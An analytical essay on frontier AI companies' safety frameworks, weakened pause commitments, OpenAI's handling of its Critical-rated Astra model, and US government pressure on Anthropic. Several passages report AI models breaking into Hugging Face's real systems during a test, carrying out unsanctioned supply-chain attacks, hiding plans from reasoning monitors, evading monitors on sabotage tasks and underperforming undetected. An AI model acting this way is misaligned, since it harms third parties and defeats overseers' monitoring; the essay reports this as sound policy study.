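Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". OpenAI's clause is stricter than that summary, because the rival's system must also lack comparable protections. The announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only a rival that releases such a system, but the framework also covers a rival that develops one without releasing it.

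Even so, the conditions may not keep protections very strong. If Larkfield blocked 95 of every 100 dangerous requests and a rival released an equally capable model that blocked 40, Larkfield could cut its own rate to 50 and still be more protective. It could also argue that the overall risk had hardly changed, since anyone who wanted dangerous help would use the rival's model. That condition about overall risk becomes easier to meet when the rival's release is more dangerous.

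OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's protections are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI does not have to disclose that this affected the decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the new version as clearer than the old one but "not much of a commitment", because OpenAI generally does not specify how certain it must be that its protections work.

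Under Google DeepMind's first framework, if protections were not ready, the company would put development or deployment on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. In the 2026 version, Google DeepMind treats rivals' conduct as an ordinary part of judging risk. It reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few protections. It can also accept security that only matches what others apply to similar models. These rules do not require it to stay ahead of the rival or to announce that it relied on the comparison. For misuse thresholds, it has to show that its protections are adequate before public release, but not before internal use or further development.

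In the same revision, Google DeepMind raised some standards by adding lower thresholds that trigger an earlier response and stronger security against insiders and well-funded criminals. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI's team, calls the revision a meaningful improvement on the whole. The reviewer mainly objects that the company does not specify who can block a release or what happens when its staff disagree.

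Meta's earlier *Frontier AI Framework* required the company to "stop development and implement the measures outlined in Table 1" if a model reached the critical threshold and could not be made safe. The new version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* of April 2026, omits the words "stop development and" from that sentence, so whether Meta must stop now depends on the measures in the table. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the new version as "more rigorous". The deletion is weak evidence on its own, but it removed Meta's plainest statement of the duty to stop.

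Anthropic's version 3 changed what happens when the company does not know how careful its rivals are. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy started from strong protections, which Anthropic could lower if rivals lacked them. The new one starts from weaker protections, which Anthropic will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. For the most capable models, the difference looks like this:

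| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Version 2 | Version 3, without a clear lead |
|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence that all have strong protections | Must have its own protections ready or pause | Must match the rivals, delaying if necessary |
| No clear evidence either way | Must have its own protections ready or pause | No duty to delay |
| Evidence that one is passing a threshold without them | May lower its protections | No duty to delay |

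The largest change is in the middle row, which covers cases where Anthropic cannot tell whether its commitments about competitors apply. Anthropic expects many such cases. The duty still applied in them under the old policy, but it no longer does under the new one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it still promises to delay until it can make a strong argument for safety, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

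### Karnofsky's case for the change

Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argues that the old policy was making Anthropic's safety work worse, partly because of the pressure to find that models lacked dangerous capabilities. He does not present the rewrite as a reluctant concession.

He also argues that a public goal motivates people only if they can reach it. His example of a goal that worked is resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. The old policy made it a company-wide goal to resist jailbreaks seeking help with chemical and biological weapons, and he believes this made Anthropic's models more resistant than they would otherwise have been. One reader replied, but was unsure, that about ten hours of effort could still defeat the protections of basically any model.

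The next level was different because it required security against state-backed hackers. According to Karnofsky, staff could either gamble on unlikely solutions or make gradual improvements and hope the requirement would not take effect soon. He compares this to a runner who goes faster when trying to beat a personal record than when trying to beat the world record.

Karnofsky describes a "grey zone" in which a company can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The original plan assumed that a developer would reach a recognisable danger point and that governments would then respond. Karnofsky now expects companies to spend a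 long time in the grey zone, where a company that paused alone would look alarmist while its rivals gained investors and staff.

This explains well why a lone pause might not persuade anyone else, but it is a weaker reason for the company not to pause. A model can be unsafe even if nobody has proved it dangerous, and developers wrote thresholds in advance partly so that they would act before they had proof. Anthropic did act without proof in May 2025, when it had to add protections but not stop. OpenAI's partial halt over Astra also began with a danger the company could not rule out. So companies can act under uncertainty when the burden is moderate. Karnofsky's argument applies best to pauses lasting years, which he thinks the old security goals might have required.

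He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had irrevocably committed itself. The same reader reported hearing of such a commitment from Anthropic employees more than a dozen times, and regards the change as a broken promise. The written policy always allowed revisions, so Anthropic did not break its terms. But people who joined or supported the company because of what its staff told them still lost an assurance they had relied on.

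### What outside reviewers concluded

Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They think dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They expect less scrutiny if Anthropic admits to high risk in a report and defends the release anyway than if it had broken an explicit promise, which would have attracted public attention and perhaps regulators. They worry that other companies will weaken their commitments in the same way without publishing similar reports. They also note that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, with outside review required only in narrow circumstances.

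They do value the Risk Reports, especially the coverage of internal models, and point out that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place. The loss of the pause also troubled them less than it did some others, because they already doubted that Anthropic would carry it out. But they think the company could have made more promises that were fairly easy to keep and didn't depend on a rival, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases models above a certain level.

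In a harsher assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached their danger thresholds. It recommended that Anthropic reverse the change in version 3.0. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic ranked first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each.

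The institute is not a neutral observer. Axios noted in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its experts share that concern. Mistral, which received a failing grade, objected that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights. One of the index's indicators records whether a company took part in the institute's own survey.

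These leanings matter more for the grades than for the finding about pauses, which anyone can check against the frameworks. The frameworks support it to different degrees. Anthropic gave up its pause commitment openly. Meta removed a phrase. Google DeepMind's first promise already had an alternative to stopping, and its later rules give more weight to rivals. OpenAI's April 2025 framework added the competitor clause but kept the instruction to halt at Critical. All four companies "weakened" their commitments, but only Anthropic clearly "voided" one. The same experts still gave Anthropic's safety framework the best grade of the nine, a B−, so they evidently considered more than the pause commitment.

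### Is an honest withdrawal better?

Williams and Freund write that Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, kept it and used the escape clause when the time came, or withdrawn it openly. They prefer open withdrawal to using the escape clause, because a company that relies on such a clause has a reason to argue that it adds little risk even when it adds a lot.

An empty promise can do harm or good, depending on how other people respond to it. Suppose Larkfield would keep its promise to stop Heron only one time in ten, while a law would always stop Heron. Without the promise, legislators have a 30 percent chance of passing that law. If the promise reassures them and the chance falls to 20 percent, the chance that something stops Heron is 20 + (80 × 0.1) = 28 percent, slightly lower than with no promise. If the promise doesn't change the chance of a law, the total rises to 30 +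 (70 × 0.1) = 37 percent, so even an unreliable promise is worth having.

Company promises seem to have helped shape laws more than prevent them, since legislators in California, New York and the European Union built on the companies' frameworks. But those laws mostly copied what companies already did. Karnofsky observes that none came close to requiring a pause, and he thinks regulators will more readily require practices that companies already follow. If he is right, legislators were unlikely to require a pause that no company would carry out. When a company openly withdraws a promise, legislators can at least see that they cannot leave the matter to the companies.

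Karnofsky does not believe that any leading company would pause or slow down much on its own because of such a policy. A prediction like that from inside a company deserves some suspicion, because the company itself decides whether it does. Announcing the prediction makes it more likely to come true, because the company can then go ahead more easily, and may also influence rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a joint pause, but neither has committed to pausing first.

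On balance, Anthropic was right to withdraw its promise to pause even if its competitors did not, mainly because the promise was distorting the measurements on which every other protection depends. It is still unproven that withdrawing the promise has made those measurements more reliable. Anthropic now has less reason to understate its models' abilities, but customers, investors and regulators would still react badly to a report of high risk. The test of its reporting will be whether it ever publishes a finding that hurts its business.

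The argument for dropping the pause does not justify every change in version 3.0. Anthropic could have dropped the pause but kept the lower threshold for AI research and the duty to write an affirmative case when a model crossed it. Writing that case would not have stopped development for years or let a rival take the lead. Some of the same analysis may appear in the Risk Reports, but Anthropic no longer has to produce it when a model can do a junior researcher's job.

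## How a company decides that a threshold has been crossed

A company can leave its safety limit unchanged and still avoid enforcing it by concluding that a new model has not reached it. That conclusion depends on a series of judgements, from the choice of tests to the chief executive's decision. OpenAI's framework and its published results for Astra show where the company makes those judgements.

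### From test scores to a ruling

OpenAI starts with automated tests that measure the dangerous ability indirectly. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the limit. OpenAI then uses slower studies, such as laboratory trials and outside assessments, to check what the scores mean.

Like Larkfield's testers, OpenAI uses a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. If that version does refuse, somebody has to decide how to count the refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives both counts for four tests of whether Astra could help a novice with the laboratory work behind a biological weapon:

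| What the test covers | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Fixing errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Astra passes the threshold on the third test only if refusals count as successes. OpenAI counted them that way, so Astra passed three of the four tests. But OpenAI suspected that two of those three had become too easy to be informative. A less cautious company could have set those two aside, leaving one test passed and one failed. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology as a precaution, and added that laboratory studies might change the conclusion.

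The thresholds also involve judgement. For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI replaced two tests with three new ones, a change it had begun planning before it tested Astra. It found the new thresholds difficult to set, and chose them after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra fell short on all three. On a cybersecurity test called ExploitBench, Astra scored 100 percent, partly from memory. In one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then used a different known flaw it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 newer flaws, on which Astra still far outperformed the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. All such measurements are less reliable when a model can detect that it is being tested, because it may then behave better or hold back ability.

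The company then has to compare the results with the written threshold. One route to Critical in cybersecurity requires success against "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI's experts had Astra attack targets that included a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, and gave it no hints. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the real product's defences. It needed another 12 hours to break the official release. It broke the operating system within 12 hours.

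Irregular, an outside security firm, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI decided that the evidence as a whole met the Critical threshold. Another company could have cited the lack of a successful attack on a fully hardened target and decided that the threshold had not been met.

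At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group can find that a model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper research, for which the framework sets no deadline. The chief executive or a delegate appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without them, so the group can warn the chief executive but cannot block a launch. A committee of the board can review those decisions, and the board can reverse them.

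### Thresholds without numbers

OpenAI's written rules leave less to judgement than most. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve company frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Frameworks could score from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, and wording such as "we may consider" earned less than "we will". Overall scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent.

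Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less on quantitative capability thresholds. They use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" in their frameworks without specifying how much help is meaningful. No company scored above 10 percent on measurable standards for its protections against misuse, such as a maximum share of jailbreaks that may succeed. A company can therefore judge that a model is below the limit, or that its protections are good enough, without having to meet a numerical standard. Only four companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, scored at least 50 percent for a policy of halting development when protections fall short.

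Some companies have removed numbers from their frameworks. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example, but the next version referred only to "historical rates". xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 omitted them. By then, its model Grok 4 had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. xAI still publishes a limit on restricted questions, but this measures what a model will answer, not what it is able to do.

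The study is limited because it scores documents rather than conduct, against a benchmark it calls aspirational. SaferAI, the authors' organisation, also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The scoring can't detect when a precise threshold is far too high.

More numbers would make a company's judgement easier to check, but judgement would still be needed. OpenAI's biology tests had exact thresholds and still allowed two conclusions. Readers can see from the table above that Astra passed three of the four tests, and can ask why OpenAI doubts two of them.

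### Acting without proof

Anthropic faced this uncertainty with Claude Opus 4, which it released on 22 May 2025. It had not shown that Opus 4 could give novices significant help with chemical or biological weapons, the ability that called for ASL-3 protections. But it had ruled this out for every earlier model and could not do so for Opus 4, so it released the model with those protections as a precaution. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, stayed at the lower level because Anthropic could still argue that it was safe there.

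The protections had to make it very unlikely that a realistic attacker could consistently get information from the model that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe. Stelling and colleagues point out that Anthropic's policy described this goal but few of the specific measures for reaching it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of the policy, made the final decision on whether the protections were adequate.

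The randomised trial that Karnofsky described had still not settled the matter more than nine months later. Such trials can easily be inconclusive. Suppose that 5 of 50 novices complete a laboratory task using only the internet, and 9 of 50 complete it with a model's help. The model may have nearly doubled their chances, or the difference may be luck. A larger trial would give a clearer answer but take longer, and the company might replace the model before the trial finished.

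Anthropic's policy required protections unless the company could rule the danger out, so Opus 4 had them from the day of its release in May 2025. If the policy had required proof of danger, the company would have had no duty to add them then or nine months later. Requiring protections without proof means that some will guard against a danger that does not exist and will block legitimate researchers.

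OpenAI's framework doesn't specify whether a model counts as Critical when the company can neither show that it has reached that level nor rule it out, as happened with one model in August 2026. OpenAI promises to start work on protections if a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, and it requires extra protections during development if a model has reached Critical or the company forecasts that it will. But the instruction to halt development applies to the Critical level itself.

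### Astra, from July to September 2026

SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* (2026) reported that in July several OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models, which did not include Astra, broke into Hugging Face's real systems while taking a test called ExploitGym, in which they had to turn known software flaws into working attacks.

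OpenAI immediately stopped using its research clusters to run its most advanced models on work that could execute code or reach the internet. It soon opened a more limited and secure route for some of this work, and reviewed the rest case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. A model that learns to attack computers this way needs a practice environment it can't break out of.

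On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and it announced this the next day. It paused the less secure Astra work, extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, and promised to have government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release.

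OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted on 18 August, disclosed the two-week pause. It added that the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while smaller training runs continued. Under the new monitoring system, automated detectors examine a model's internal activity, its reasoning and its actions. If they flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI said the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the compute used to run the monitored models.

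The large run restarted on 28 August, four days before OpenAI declared that Astra was Critical and that its protections were sufficient. On 3 September the company began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations, and *GPT-6 Astra* promised access to paying ChatGPT users within days. OpenAI kept the most dangerous abilities restricted. In its tests, Astra with standard access completed 2.4 percent of requests to build a demonstration attack on a software flaw, while the version for approved security professionals completed 92 percent.

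The table compares these steps with the April 2025 framework:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What the framework required |
|---|---|---|
| After the July incident | Restricted risky research and paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks | No set response to an incident |
| 7 August | Could not rule out Critical; paused Astra work below the new security standard | Extra protections if OpenAI forecast that Astra would reach Critical; a halt only if it had |
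| 18 August | Kept the largest run on hold but continued smaller ones | If Astra was Critical, a halt until OpenAI had specified adequate protections |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run under new requirements | If Astra was Critical, adequate protections during development |
| 1 September | Declared Astra Critical and its protections sufficient | Sufficient protections during development and before release |
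| 3 September | Began the release | A recommendation from the advisory group and a final decision by leadership |

On a strict reading, the duty to halt never took effect, because by the time OpenAI declared Astra Critical, it had already specified the protections that would end a halt. On a more cautious reading, in which "cannot rule out" was enough to trigger the duty, the halt would have begun on 7 August and covered all further development of Astra. OpenAI's response fell between what the two readings required.

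In the framework, OpenAI also said that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. On 18 August it was still planning the update, and in September it applied the old definition of Critical almost word for word. The framework lists the security measures that a High model needs but has no such list for a Critical one. OpenAI therefore wrote the requirements for resuming work while the work was on hold, and then decided that it had met them.

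### What outsiders could confirm

OpenAI alone decided when to pause, when to resume, whether Astra was Critical and whether its protections were good enough. OpenAI's leadership relied on an internal report that the company keeps partly private, in part because the full contents could help attackers. The dates when training stopped and restarted come from the company's own statements.

Outside testers contributed evidence to some of these decisions, but none had the power to stop Astra's release. Besides Irregular's cyber tests, the nonprofit SecureBio tested Astra's biological abilities. Four private organisations searched for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. The system card also lists tests of Astra's behaviour by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. Such testers' access and independence are a separate problem.

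The strongest outside confirmation came on 1 December, almost three months after the launch. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, reported tests in which models attacked a simulated company network. The institute had given the network strong security and had not planted any way to break in. Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, compromised the network without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute concluded that the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

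The test conditions favoured the models. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute had switched off their cyber protections, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave them a head start. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The test is good evidence that OpenAI classified Astra correctly, but it cannot show whether the released version is safe, because that version has its protections on.

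The evidence about Astra's own conduct is less reassuring. When OpenAI repeated the hardest ExploitGym tasks with decoy systems nearby, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the decoys in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. On 28 September, however, the AI Security Institute reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people will install) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The tests differ, so both results can be true, but the second suggests that good behaviour in OpenAI's test does not carry over to every setting. OpenAI had warned on 9 September that an absence of failures in its tests does not establish reliability elsewhere.

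Monitoring is meant to catch such behaviour, but according to the system card, Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating plans in the written reasoning that monitors read. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded at sabotage tasks, and it could deliberately underperform in tests without detection. OpenAI still judged the protections sufficient as a whole, and the framework sets no numerical standard that would have required a different conclusion.

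### Did the threshold change anything?

OpenAI made real sacrifices when it held back its largest planned training run, moved research to more secure systems and took on a large monitoring bill. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time the company had paused any part of its development over safety. OpenAI also put its most serious cyber label on a product it was about to sell, even though Irregular's result gave it an argument for waiting.

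It is less clear how much of this was due to the threshold. According to OpenAI's later account, the two-week pause came after the Hugging Face incident, so the pause would probably have happened without any threshold. The company told reporters that its new protections were not a direct reaction to that incident, although the incident had shown how urgent they were. The stricter rules for Astra, the monitoring of all its work with tools, and the halt to research that did not yet comply all followed the 7 August finding, so they are better evidence of the threshold's effect.

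The delay was also short. Astra came out 27 days after OpenAI announced the finding, so the finding cannot have delayed it by more than about four weeks. The delay may have been shorter, since OpenAI had not published a launch date. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* reported that most research and product work continued during the slowdown.

The threshold probably led OpenAI to strengthen Astra's protections before release, which is much of a threshold's purpose. This does not show that the company would delay a release for long. OpenAI had protections it considered adequate within a month, so it never had to choose between keeping its limit and keeping its lead, as Larkfield would with protections four months away. If OpenAI faces that choice with a later model, it will decide under a framework it has already said it will revise.

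## How governments loosen or tighten limits in the name of national interest

OpenAI decided for itself how long to hold Astra back. A government can change such a decision, often without passing an AI safety law.

Suppose Larkfield has halted Heron for four months and its government wants the model sooner. The defence ministry could refuse to buy from Larkfield until it drops a restriction, or threaten to bar it from all government work. The national legislature could cancel a provincial law that requires the halt. The government could offer Larkfield cheap electricity and chips if it keeps to its launch date. It could also decline to regulate AI at all because a foreign rival is close behind.

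Most of these powers can also tighten limits. The ministry could buy only models with well-guarded weights, and a grant could pay for security staff so that Larkfield finishes its protections in two months instead of four. Export officials could forbid Larkfield to supply Heron to foreigners. In the first half of 2026, the American government used procurement and exclusion on Anthropic to remove limits, and an export order to impose one.

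### What the Pentagon wanted from Claude

The fullest public record of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. Since March 2025, the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

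These were limits on what a customer could do with a model, not capability thresholds. Anthropic could not enforce them technically because it could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or change or shut down a model once the Pentagon was running it. It depended on the Pentagon to keep its word.

At first the Pentagon did not treat Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude as a danger. It gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, while discussing a new use of Claude on a military platform, it told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, and that it was not reliable enough for weapons, where a mistake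 could be grave.

The Pentagon held that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed it to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, later also raised a practical objection. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. No commander would want to depend on that call. Amodei answered that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, and he offered to help it switch.

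### From ultimatum to blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. This second threat contradicted the first, which treated Claude as too dangerous to use.

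Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, which dropped the implied promise to pause, is dated the same day as the meeting. The timing is poor evidence that the Pentagon caused the change, because the dispute in the court record concerns the two limits on use, and Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for a year.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation, which no American company had received before, and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in its *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that a company that used Claude for its customer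 service chatbot could not have been a defence contractor under that ban.

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic on 3 March under two laws. Section 3252 lets him exclude suppliers from national security systems if an adversary might sabotage or subvert them. Section 4713 is broader, according to A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*.

In his four-page memo to justify the designation, Michael described a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, two days after writing the memo, he emailed Amodei about a new contract and said "we are very close here".

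### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one in California over section 3252 and the wider bans, and one in Washington, D.C., over section 4713. Lin temporarily blocked the California measures on 26 March. On 27 August, she ruled against the government on most claims, finding that it had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and had no authority to make contractors boycott Anthropic. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

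The appeals court in Washington deferred more to the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during a conflict. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from doing work the contract allowed (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

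The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it on Defense Department work, but Lin's ruling forbids the wider boycott. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal her decision. Anthropic asked the full Washington court on 13 October to rehear the other case, and the court had not decided on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

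The two rulings concern different laws and rest on different views of the danger. Katsas's concern is plausible for future models, since a developer that objects to a use could train the next version to refuse it. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new model before using it. Such tests might miss something, as OpenAI's results for Astra suggest, but that is a reason to worry about every supplier. Lin has better evidence about the government's motives, because officials who truly feared sabotage would hardly have threatened to compel the developer to supply them or kept negotiating a contract with it.

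Anthropic has kept both restrictions despite the pressure, but resisting was expensive. The company gave evidence that if the bans returned, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its defence-related revenue and its 2026 revenue would fall by several billion dollars. Hegseth had also told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised its concerns. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, told his staff that the protections in that deal were "safety theater".

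In the earlier payoff table, a government that acts this way lowers a developer's payoff for keeping a limit and raises its rival's payoff for having none. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Other developers can conclude that they risk the same punishment, even if the government never threatens them.

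### The order that took Fable 5 offline

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The rule applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day.

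Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) recounts press reports that an American company had warned senior officials of a way around the models' protections. Anyone who used it could get the models to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the government did not publish the letter. Outsiders therefore could not judge the government's reasoning.

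Lutnick relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets his department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

Both legal grounds were questionable. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests it did not already have it. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the order covered foreigners from every country. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Mayer Brown nevertheless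 thought the models' reported abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. Anthropic described the approved users as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption did not cover Fable 5. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that, following a review, the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, 18 days after the order.

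On the day of the partial exemption, another developer accepted a milder restriction. It had shown its next models to the government before launch. At the government's request, it released them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It called this a "short-term step" and expected a broader release within weeks. The arrangement was voluntary, in line with a 2 June executive order inviting developers to work with the government on releases.

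| | Pentagon | Commerce Department |
|---|---|---|
| What the government feared | Claude would refuse lawful military work | Foreign attackers would misuse Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| What it required | An end to two limits on use | A licence before any foreigner got access |
| Legal basis | Two laws on supply chain risk | Export-control law |
| Effect on limits | Pressure to loosen them | A temporary limit stricter than Anthropic's own |
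| Result | Anthropic kept its limits; the courts split | Both models went offline for up to 18 days |

The June order led to two of the world's most capable models going offline within about a day, which no safety framework has achieved. But it cut off harmless users along with dangerous ones, and it did not show other developers what would trigger the next order. Mayer Brown suggested that the department could instead publish the technical features that concern it. According to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases but wants a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

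### Overriding the states and delaying European rules

The same American administration has generally opposed binding limits on AI. On his first day in office in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring developers to report their largest training runs and safety test results to the government. Republicans in Congress then tried to stop states from setting their own limits. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. An attempt to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill failed in December.

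Trump instead signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. He also called for a bill to replace state rules with a national one. In the order, he argued that American companies could not win the AI race while complying with fifty different sets of rules.

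A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and California's SB 53 took effect three weeks after the order. The complaint about fifty sets of rules is reasonable, because a developer cannot easily train a different model for each state. But a single national rule solves that problem only if it contains the limit. If Congress overrode the law requiring Larkfield to follow its own framework without replacing it, Larkfield would have fewer rules to follow and no legal duty to halt Heron.

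The European Union has also softened some of its plans to help its companies compete. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties on "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants. These duties had been due to start in August 2026. Under the proposal they could start as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Commission presented the delay as part of a drive to simplify digital rules and strengthen competitiveness. Another reason was that the technical standards companies needed were late.

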